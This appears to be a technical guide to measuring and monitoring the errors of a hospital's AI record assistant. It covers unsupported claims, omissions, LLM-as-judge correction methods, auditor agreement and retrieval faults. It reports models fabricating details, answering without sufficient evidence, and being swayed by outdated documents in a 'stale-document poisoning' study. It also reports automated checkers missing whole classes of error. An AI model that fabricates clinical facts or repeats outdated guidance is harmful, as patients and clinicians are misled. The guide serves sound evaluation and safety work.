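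Stanford's 2.33 unsupported claims per summary is an average count. About half of the summaries contained none or one, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. The auditors could learn more from reading some of those summaries than from the average alone. The average included 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, compared with 0.74 and 1.75 in the pilot, so almost all of the small improvement was in inaccuracies. People who reviewed the pilot's errors by hand mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong inferences about the overall plan of care.

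Stanford's method cuts each summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the record for each. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then decides whether the record supports every relevant fact in the piece and explains its decision in one or two sentences. A further step sorts the problems in those explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies. The method does not produce a rate per claim, because it never counts the supported claims. It costs less than checking every claim, but the short explanation could leave out some errors when a piece contains several, and an error in the overlap between two pieces could count twice. The method is still useful for comparing periods if the hospital keeps it the same and corrects for the checker's mistakes.

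Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors then compared each note with its transcript on a platform called CREOLA. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of these were major. The doctors classed 43% of the hallucinations as fabrications, 30% as negations, which contradicted a relevant fact, 17% as mixing up unrelated topics, and 10% as giving a cause that nobody had mentioned.

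The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and the share of notes containing a hallucination could be much higher. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one, but 54 of the sentences came from a single set of 25 notes, so the maximum is 36%. For that set, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing each note, a step meant to improve precision. A similar set without this step had nine hallucinations. The overall rate averages 18 experiments, some of which went badly, so it does not describe any one tool that a clinic might buy. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company that built the platform.

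Other studies report rates per summary. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination, although the average potential for harm was low. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates in medical summarisation range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that variation may reflect differences in what researchers counted, as well as in how good the models were.

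### Checking whether cited sources support the claims

Many tools attach a citation to each statement, so an auditor can start by checking the citations. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) described SourceCheckup, an early attempt to do this automatically. It put medical questions to a model, split the answers into statements and compared each statement with the pages the model had cited. In one answer, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator, but the cited source discussed only a newer type that uses less energy.

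*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the study, with seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements and nearly half of answers lacked full support. If unsupported statements occurred at random, an answer with five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one. So either the answers were very short, or the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them.

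Those models are now old, and newer ones are much better at some parts of the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of clinical guidelines. Each model had to support every claim with an exact quotation. Most managed to attach a genuine quotation to over 90% of their claims, but the quotations often covered only part of the claim:

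| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by the model's quotations | Claims fully supported after a search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |

The last column shows the results after Zhang and colleagues searched the sections each model had read for better quotations. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 percentage points to less than 8. In most of its apparent failures, therefore, Claude Opus 5 had chosen a poor quotation for a claim that did have a basis in what it read. A clinician who reads only the quotations would still be unable to confirm those claims. A hospital could reasonably report both measures, one for how easily users can check an answer and one for whether the evidence supports it.

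Claims are harder to support when a tool has to find its own sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested AI research assistants that search the web and write cited reports on a wide range of subjects. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

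As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150 steps, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant citations both stayed above 92%, so a monitoring programme that checked only those would have missed the decline. Some claims may have been marked unsupported because of the scoring rules, which treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it.

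A claim may also have support somewhere other than its own citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared chatbots' claims with all the pages each chatbot had cited or found. A substantial share had support from another page cited in the same answer, and others had support only from search results the chatbot had not cited. Some had no support in either place and may have come from the model's training. For the hospital, a misplaced citation is a nuisance, but a claim about a patient that appears nowhere in the record could be dangerous. Auditors should therefore search the rest of the evidence before calling a claim unsupported.

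Results vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The models, tasks and scoring rules differed, so the hospital cannot use any of these figures as its baseline.

### Why omissions need a separate check

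All of these methods start from what the tool wrote, so they can't find what it left out. Suppose the patient in the example is allergic to penicillin and the summary doesn't mention it. All ten claims could be correct, and these methods would still miss the omission.

Leaving out information can lower a tool's error rate. If the assistant had omitted the apixaban dose, the summary would have had one unsupported claim out of nine instead of two out of ten, and the severity-weighted rate would have fallen from 0.11 to about 0.01. The summary would still have lacked the correct dose.

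To find omissions, auditors have to start from the source and check whether each important fact appears in the output. The doctors in the CREOLA study did this by marking every clinically relevant transcript sentence that was missing from the note. They found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and classed 286 of them as major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 17% of omissions), but there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

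Users of deployed tools also notice missing information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 written comments from ten physicians on summaries inside their record system. Most of the feedback was positive, but the physicians who reported inaccuracies mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. They could report only the gaps they noticed, so there were probably more.

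Better instructions can reduce omissions. In one series of CREOLA experiments, Asgari and colleagues told the model how to organise a note and to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever. Major omissions fell from 61 to none across 25 notes, and minor ones fell from 130 to 54. In another comparison, clinicians' own notes had fewer omissions than the model's but slightly more hallucinations. The experiments used small sets of mock consultations, and it's unclear how well the gains would apply to real patients with long histories.

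Long histories also make the check harder. The CREOLA transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, which a doctor can read in full, but a hospital record may contain years of notes. Auditors therefore need a short list of facts that an answer must include. For a summary of an inpatient's stay, this might cover drug allergies, blood thinners, active diagnoses and abnormal results that still need follow-up. The auditor should write the full list from the record before reading the answer, because a fluent summary can seem complete even when it omits important facts. The list also has to fit the request. If a doctor asks only when the patient started apixaban, the assistant is right to leave out where she lives.

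The hospital can then report the share of required facts that are missing, and the share of answers that lack at least one serious fact. Software could do some of this work, but automatic omission measures are still crude. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) used one based on close matches in wording, so it can count a correct paraphrase as an omission. Nobody had compared its results with clinicians' judgements. The hospital would have to make that comparison on its own summaries before using such a measure.

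## Correcting for the automated checker's own mistakes

The hospital's auditors read 500 answers a month, but an automated checker could read all 20,000. Suppose the hospital installs a checker for serious unsupported claims, and it flags 5% of answers in its first month. The auditors found such claims in only 2.6% of answers at baseline. The tool may be no worse than before, because the checker makes mistakes. When serious unsupported claims are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases it finds.

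### Why the flag rate is not the error rate

Two numbers describe the checker's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it doesn't flag. If sensitivity is 0.80, specificity is 0.97 and 2.6% of answers are bad, a month looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 416 | 104 | 520 |
| Good answers | 584 | 18,896 | 19,480 |
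| All answers | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The checker wrongly flags only 3% of good answers, but there are 37 good answers for every bad one, so 58% of its flags are false alarms. If half of all answers were bad, fewer than 4% of its flags would be false alarms.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this checker's mistakes. The checker gives the right verdict on 96.6% of answers, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 97.4%.

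### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the hospital knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flag rate to the true error rate, θ. Some flags come from bad answers and the rest from good ones:

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

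θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%.

The correction depends heavily on the checker's specificity. If specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.96, the checker wrongly flags 779 good answers instead of 584, and the flag rate rises to about 6% although the tool hasn't changed. If the hospital still uses 0.97 in the formula, it will calculate an error rate of 3.9% and start looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

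The formula's denominator is zero for a checker that flags at random, and a small denominator magnifies every error in the other numbers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator before trusting any corrected result.

In practice, the hospital has to estimate the checker's sensitivity and specificity from answers that auditors have graded. Suppose the checker flags 10 of the 13 bad answers in the monthly sample and 15 of the 487 good ones. The 95% interval for sensitivity is about 50% to 92%. The interval for specificity is much narrower, at 95.0% to 98.1%, but it matters more because if the checker wrongly flags 5% of good answers, false alarms could account for the entire flag rate.

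Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Written for error rates, its basic form is:

variance = [f(1 − f)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/G + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/B] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flag rate among N answers, Se and Sp are the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and G and B are the numbers of answers that auditors graded good and bad. For the hospital, the standard error is 1.07 percentage points, compared with 0.71 if it ignores the checker and counts only the 13 answers that auditors graded bad. The specificity term contributes more than four-fifths of the variance.

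Published uses of the correction have the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, sensitivity was 0.871 and specificity 0.968. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched three of the 94 pairs that did not make similar points, so its false alarm rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. The correction gives a negative result whenever the flag rate is below the false alarm rate, and the study set such results to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one film dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

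Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected checker does better than human grading alone with the same labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% in the most favourable case, when half of the answers are bad. When only 2.6% are bad, as at the hospital, both must be at least about 98%. They tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

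### Prediction-powered inference

A better way to use the same audits is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced. The checker scores every answer, auditors grade a random subset, and the difference between their verdicts in that subset corrects the checker's average:

estimated rate = flag rate for all answers + (bad answers − flagged answers) / audited answers

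The last fraction uses only the audited answers. In the example, the checker flags 25 of the 500 audited answers and the auditors find 13 bad ones, so the estimate is 5% + (13 − 25)/500 = 2.6%. The estimate is unbiased even if the checker is poor, as long as the sample is random. If the hospital audits risky answers more often than others, it has to weight the audited answers as before.

The estimate is unbiased but not necessarily precise. The simple version narrows the interval only if the checker and auditors disagree rarely enough. As a rough rule, when bad answers are rare, disagreements must be even rarer. Here they disagree on 3.4% of answers and only 2.6% are bad, so adding the checker widens the interval.

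A tuned version gives the checker less weight:

estimated rate = audited error rate + λ × (flag rate for all answers − flag rate in the audit)

With λ = 0 the hospital ignores the checker, and with λ = 1 it uses the simple version. The best value for this checker is about 0.4. Suppose the monthly sample happens to contain 16 bad answers and 30 flagged ones. The audited error rate is 3.2%, but the checker flagged 6% of the sample and only 5% of the month's answers, which suggests the auditors drew an unusually bad batch. The tuned estimate is 3.2% + 0.4 × (5% − 6%) = 2.8%.

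Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variances of these methods. Applied to the hospital's 500 audits, their formulas give:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0.71 | ±1.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.07 | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered, simple | 0.84 | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.59 | ±1.2 |

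With the tuned version, 500 audits are as informative as about 720 would be on their own. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similar gain on 568 conversations that experts had graded for safety risks. Their checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated 65.5% of the conversations as risky, while the experts rated 52.5% as risky. After correction, 100 expert labels were as informative as 143 to 157 would have been on their own.

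In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if an automated checker is no more accurate than the model it checks, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

Tuning can also make the estimate worse in small samples, because the hospital has to estimate λ from the same few audits. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned method can then do worse than audits alone, and that using the same labels to choose λ and estimate the rate tends to make intervals too narrow. The paper recommends splitting the labels in two, choosing λ on each half for use on the other, and averaging the results. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per batch for the usual intervals, but the hospital would need more, since 50 answers would contain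 only one or two bad ones.

Old audits can also bias the estimate. Suppose the true error rate doubles to 5.2% while the checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the flag rate rises to 7.0%. Prediction-powered inference with last month's correction of −2.4 points gives 4.6%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 5.2%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. But if specificity has fallen instead, both methods give wrong estimates with old audits. The hospital already grades a fresh random sample every month, so it should use the tuned method with that month's audits.

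### When auditors disagree

All of these corrections assume that the auditors' verdicts are correct. If auditors wrongly failed 1% of good answers, the measured error rate would be about 3.6% instead of 2.6%, and no correction for the checker's mistakes would reveal the auditors' errors.

The hospital can measure agreement by having two auditors grade the same answers independently. Suppose each finds 13 bad answers in 500, but only 8 are the same. The auditors agree on 490 of the 500 answers, or 98%, but on only 8 of the 18 that at least one of them marked as bad.

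Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two auditors who each failed 2.6% of answers at random would agree about 94.9% of the time, so κ is (0.98 − 0.949) / (1 − 0.949), or about 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha suits larger groups of auditors, and the intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. The hospital should publish the counts alongside any of these statistics, because κ can be low when errors are rare even if the auditors seldom disagree.

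A third auditor can then settle the 10 disputed answers. If 5 of them count as bad, the total is 13, the hospital's headline figure. The hospital can also report that the rate would be 1.6% if it counted only errors both auditors found, and 3.6% if it counted every error either found. That range shows how much the rate depends on the auditors' judgement, which the sampling interval leaves out.

A second auditor costs less if they review only suspected errors, but this review can only remove errors from the count. The hospital should therefore also send a random sample of passed answers for a second review.

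Some disputes have no correct answer. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more, and that such variation long predates AI. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) excluded 14% of its 1,726 reports when scoring the checkers, because two radiologists found them too ambiguous or incomplete to say whether the patient had a brain haemorrhage. The remaining reports had clear answers to score against, but a deployed checker also has to handle the ambiguous ones. The hospital should keep an "undetermined" category, report its size, and rewrite the grading rules if the same kind of dispute keeps returning.

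Auditors also need to grade before they see the checker's verdict, because a checker can appear more accurate than it is if auditors copy it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o on whether cited passages supported sentences in AI-written answers. On a three-level scale, the assessors gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its verdict first. The two conditions covered different topics, so seeing the verdict may not explain the whole increase.

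### How accurate language-model checkers are

In Thakur and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human assessors. In the 6,742 cases that the assessors graded from scratch, GPT-4o found no support in 18% and the assessors found none in 35%. A third assessor then re-graded 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o (κ = 0.27) than with the original assessors (κ = 0.07). Both values are low, so the result reflects the difficulty of judging partial support as much as the performance of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

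Flanders and colleagues tested nine language models as checkers for a tool that looked for brain haemorrhages on scans and was already in use at 14 hospitals. The models checked the tool's results against the radiologists' reports. The best model had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.72. Performance on ordinary reports was probably better, because the reviewed reports came mostly from cases where the tool and the checkers disagreed. A record-assistant checker with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 30% of the hospital's answers, and more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

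The choice of checker also changed the tool's apparent performance. On a correlation measure where 1 is perfect, the haemorrhage tool scored 0.522 with GPT-4o as the reference and 0.571 with a majority vote of all nine models.

Language models can also favour answers for the wrong reasons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that early language-model judges tended to rate longer answers higher and, when comparing two answers, usually favoured the first. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that judges may reward answers that look well sourced but use evidence no better, and that attempts to remove such biases can hide real improvements. Position bias matters little when a checker grades one answer at a time, but a bias towards long or heavily cited answers could make it miss errors in the summaries that contain the most claims.

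Evidence is mixed on whether checkers favour output from related models. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe this self-preference as well documented and advise choosing a checker from a different model family. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* found no sign of it. The checker's net bias was −0.041 on items from its own vendor's model and −0.039 on the others. However, that checker only matched product titles to a catalogue, so a shared writing style had little chance to influence it.

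A checker's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers, even without favouritism. Fiedler had two models judge Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. The gap was much smaller for mathematics. Mistral Large showed the same pattern as Gemma 4 despite being unrelated to either answering model, so family resemblance can't be the main explanation. The hospital therefore can't assume that a checker it tested on the assistant's old model will work equally well on the new one.

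There seem to be few direct measurements of the same checker before and after an update. Even without an update, a checker may contradict itself. *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post summarising other people's research, reports Krippendorff's alpha values from 0.3 to 0.8 when judges grade the same input twice. The hospital can cheaply test its own checker for this by running it several times on the same answers.

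### The case for and against automated checking

The strongest argument for automation is that people can't read everything. At ten minutes per answer, grading 500 answers takes about 83 hours, and grading 20,000 would take more than 3,300. Some preparatory work is also far cheaper to automate. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a scoring guide for one case at about $29.50 if a clinician writes it and $0.02 if a language model does.

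A checker is also much better than random sampling at finding individual errors. Reading its 1,000 monthly flags would take about 167 hours and uncover 416 bad answers, or one for every 2.4 answers read, compared with one for every 38 in a random audit. If the hospital wants to correct faulty summaries before they affect care, this matters much more than the modest gain in precision from prediction-powered inference.

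The main objection is that a checker can miss whole classes of error for as long as it runs. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers found 23 defects and the automated quality gate flagged none. In a larger set of 220, the language model behind the gate had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 conversations, most of them about order confirmation. But its scoring form had no category for such faults, and nobody had connected its scores to the gate. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct the results of a gate like this, because its denominator is zero when sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1. The hospital should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole process, up to the point where a person receives the warning.

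Automated checking is worth having if the hospital keeps its random audit. Without that audit, the hospital could not tell whether the tool or the checker had become worse.

### When to recalibrate the checker

A single month's audit is too small to detect a drop in specificity from 0.97 to 0.96. Among 487 good answers, false alarms would rise from about 15 to 19, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even three months of audits, with about 1,460 good answers and 39 bad ones, are only enough to estimate specificity to within about one percentage point and sensitivity to within about 13 points.

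Changes to the checker itself are easier to detect, because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same graded answers and examine every verdict that differs. Fiedler cites engineering guidance that recommends this. It doesn't help when the assistant changes, since the stored answers came from the old assistant. The hospital needs both kinds of check:

| When | What the hospital does |
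|---|---|
| Every month | Auditors grade 500 random answers without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the hospital recalculates the error rate |
| Every three months | It pools the audits to re-estimate sensitivity and specificity, and has a second auditor re-grade a random selection |
| Before the checker's model, instructions or evidence search changes | It runs both versions on the same graded answers |
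| After the assistant's model, instructions or retrieval changes | Auditors grade new answers, and the hospital stops using the old sensitivity and specificity |
| When the grading rules change | Auditors grade one batch under both sets of rules |

The hospital shouldn't use these graded answers to improve the checker's instructions, or the checker will look better on them than on new answers. The hospital can set aside a separate batch for that. If it deletes the evidence behind its graded answers, it will have to grade a new batch each time the checker changes.

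## Detecting missing, outdated or unreachable sources

The hospital can't tell from a corrected error rate what to repair. In the apixaban example, retrieval found the March letter but missed the April note with the lower dose, so a better model would probably not have helped. The hospital therefore has to find out where evidence gets lost before it reaches the model. Software can do much of this work on all 20,000 monthly answers.

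### Where retrieval can fail

Retrieval usually relies on an index, a searchable copy of the documents that the software updates at intervals. When a clinician asks a question, the tool checks what that person may see, turns the question into one or more searches, ranks the results and passes the best ones to the model. Faults at different stages can produce the same fluent wrong answer, so the hospital needs a separate measure for each stage:

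| Stage | Possible fault | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A document is missing, superseded or withdrawn | Share of citations to superseded or withdrawn documents |
| Index | The copy is out of date | Age of the newest indexed item |
| Access | The tool refuses a permitted document or opens a forbidden one | Results for test accounts with known permissions |
| Query | The search uses the wrong words or dates | Share of searches that return nothing (empty-retrieval rate) |
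| Ranking | The right passage comes too far down the list | Recall at k on questions with known sources |
| Model input | The software cuts the passage to save space | Share of selected passages that reach the model in full |
| Tool call | A database times out or a component crashes | Timeout rate, and number of answers given without evidence |
| Citation | The link or document identifier leads nowhere | Share of citations that open (citation resolution rate) |

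The hospital should track the age of the newest indexed item separately for each type of document. If the radiology feed stops on Monday, the newest item in the whole index will still be only minutes old on Friday, because blood tests keep arriving. The hospital should also compare the newest indexed item of each type with the newest one in the original system, rather than with the current time, since a quiet clinic may have nothing new to copy. Comparing the number of documents in the two systems will reveal any that never arrived.

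Some delay in the data may be built into the system. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to patient records at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo through a database that copied new data every 24 hours. The delay didn't matter for the study, which used old cases. But a tool in daily use with the same delay could miss a blood result that had been in the record for most of a day.

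An access fault can expose records a user shouldn't see or block records the user should see. Before Scout's wider release, Duke's security review found that an early standalone version relied on the main record system to limit which patients a user could look up, and did not enforce the limit itself. Yeh and colleagues report that Duke fixed this and that testers who deliberately tried to extract data across patients failed. Wrongly blocked access is harder to notice. If the tool can't open a patient's restricted psychiatric notes, the model may write that the patient has no psychiatric history. The hospital can test for both faults with two accounts, one that should be able to open a particular note and one that shouldn't.

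At Keio, most errors came from the model's queries or its interpretation of the results. The team ran six tasks on eight patients' records, ten times each. GPT-4.1 always picked the right search tool, but it sometimes chose a date range so wide that the results exceeded the tool's record limit. At other times it searched a single day and missed the relevant result. For one patient, it gave the wrong white blood cell count in five of the ten runs, so one correct run would not have shown that it was reliable.

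The empty-retrieval rate can reveal searches that are too narrow. Suppose 1% of the hospital's searches normally return nothing, often because the patient never had the test. A rise to 3% in one department would be worth investigating. Searches that are too broad still return records, so the hospital should separately count searches that hit their record limit.

### Recall and planted questions

The usual measure of ranking, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, is recall at k:

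recall at k = relevant documents among the top k results / all relevant documents

Suppose the March letter and the April note are the two relevant documents for a question about apixaban. If the letter ranks second in the results and the note fourteenth, recall at 10 is 1/2 and recall at 20 is 2/2. Recall counts both documents equally, but the note, which is missing from the top 10, is the one with the current dose. The hospital should therefore also mark the document that settles each question and report how often it appears in the top k.

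Raising k can only improve recall, but it gives the model more text to read. At Keio, long lists of repeated prescriptions and infusions were sometimes too long for an earlier model to process. GPT-4.1 could process them, but Masayoshi and colleagues warn that very long inputs raise costs and may make answers worse.

Calculating recall requires knowing which documents are relevant. The hospital's auditors already look for these when they compare 500 answers with the full record, so they can list them at the same time. For daily monitoring, the hospital can use planted questions. It adds a few fictional patients to the live system, clearly marked so that no clinician mistakes them for real ones, and gives each a chart with known contents. Every night, software submits questions whose answers are in particular documents and checks whether retrieval finds those documents.

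The software should check the retrieved documents as well as the answers, because a model can be right by luck or from general knowledge. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading 2024 models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was not enough to settle them. Planted questions should ask for something arbitrary, such as a date or an unusual dose, rather than a yes or no, which a model has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

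A planted document can also be used to measure delay. The hospital adds a note with a new made-up value each morning and asks the assistant for that value every hour until it finds it. The measured delay covers the whole route from the record to the answer, including steps that the index's own timestamps may miss.

Fifty planted questions a night would reveal a stopped feed by the next morning, but they're much less likely to catch occasional faults. If a fault affects 2% of searches at random, the chance that every question passes is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, on one night and about 5% over three nights. For a fault that affects one search in a thousand, reaching the same 5% would take 60 nights. It is often quicker to cause a rare failure deliberately and see what the tool does.

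### Answers without evidence

A model that receives no evidence should report that, but it may answer anyway. When antibiotic data were unavailable at Keio, GPT-4.1 sometimes returned an error message. In one case, it instead reported that the patient was taking ceftriaxone and vancomycin, which it had copied from an example in its instructions. A clinician could easily have believed this, because the team had selected only patients who had received vancomycin.

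Retrieval can make a model less likely to decline a question when it lacks the information to answer. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Accuracy improved overall, but when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models they tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Duke designed Scout to prevent answers without evidence. Gao and colleagues describe a main model that plans the work and sends helper programs, called subagents, to search the notes, laboratory results and medications. The main model then writes the answer, and users can open the passage behind each citation. A separate check makes sure that Scout has evidence before it answers.

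The retrieval fault that Duke found in May 2026 exposed a gap in this check. The check ran only once, after the subagent's turn, so a badly timed failure could in principle have let an unsupported answer through.

Duke moved the check to just before the final answer and added two regression tests to catch the fault if it returns. Before every deployment, the tests confirm that Scout can't generate an answer without supporting evidence. The incident also led Duke to build an error-reporting form into the tool, because staff could no longer sort reports from informal channels quickly enough.

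The hospital could write similar tests for its own assistant, stopping retrieval before it returns anything in one test and halfway through in another. The halfway test matters because a check for missing evidence may accept incomplete evidence. If a search returns the March letter but crashes before it reaches the April note, the assistant has some evidence but gives the wrong dose. Each component should report whether it finished, and the assistant should warn the user if one didn't.

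In live use, the hospital can use software to search every trace for answers that make claims about a patient but have no retrieved passages. There should be none. The hospital also needs to count requests that never got an answer. Duke's analysis of computing demand covered 73,969 tasks, of which 66,286 had a recorded response. The other 7,683 may reflect crashes, requests that users abandoned and gaps in the log, which need different fixes. One in ten of the recorded responses took longer than 153 seconds, so a two-minute time limit would have cut off more than a tenth of them.

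### Outdated documents

Many search tools turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. This method is poor at distinguishing old facts from new ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a deadline from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. The paper cites a test in which a system that tracked versions answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

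Software that compares a new fact with stored ones has the same difficulty. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that contradictions were, on average, more similar to the original fact than rephrasings were. For example, changing "5 mg twice a day" to "2.5 mg twice a day" alters one number, while a harmless paraphrase may alter every word.

An outdated document can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed, with and without a document that gave the old guidance. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of these wrong after reading one outdated document. This shows that a strong model offers little protection when retrieval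 finds only the outdated document. The 89% error rate can't be assumed for deployed tools, because real searches often return newer documents as well.

The tool's instructions also made a large difference. Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers after seeing it, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When told to follow the document, they abandoned 66% and 75%. Developers often tell a model to rely on retrieved text so that it won't invent things, but the same instruction may make it more likely to repeat outdated guidance.

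Putting dates on documents is not enough to make models reliably use current guidance. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the same document was valid on some dates and not on others. This had little effect on the models' answers. If the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in at least 47. The smaller models improved less. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

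*NuggetIndex* (2026) also points out that recent documents can contain outdated facts, while some facts in old documents still hold. If a doctor's note from May copies the medication list from March, and the apixaban dose has changed since then, the newest document has the wrong dose. Sorting by date would then make the assistant's answer worse.

The hospital can add an expiry date field to each guideline and policy, and keep expired versions out of ordinary searches. It can then report the share of citations that point to expired versions. That measure doesn't suit patient records, because an old letter is often what the clinician wants. For these records, the hospital should instead count answers about a patient's current state that rely on an older entry when a newer one exists. For drug doses, software could compare each answer with the active medication list and send any differences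 to an auditor.

### Withdrawn research and dead links

Journals sometimes retract, or formally withdraw, a paper, for example because its data were unreliable. Retractions matter for tools that answer questions from medical research, though the hospital's assistant reads only patient records. The retraction notice is often a separate document from the paper, so a search can find one without the other. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about 12,229 of them. The study checked 145 of these and found that nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction for 115.

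Asking the model whether a paper has been retracted is therefore not a useful test. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide public attention. Each model described at least 82% of them as not retracted. The models rarely described other papers as retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it.

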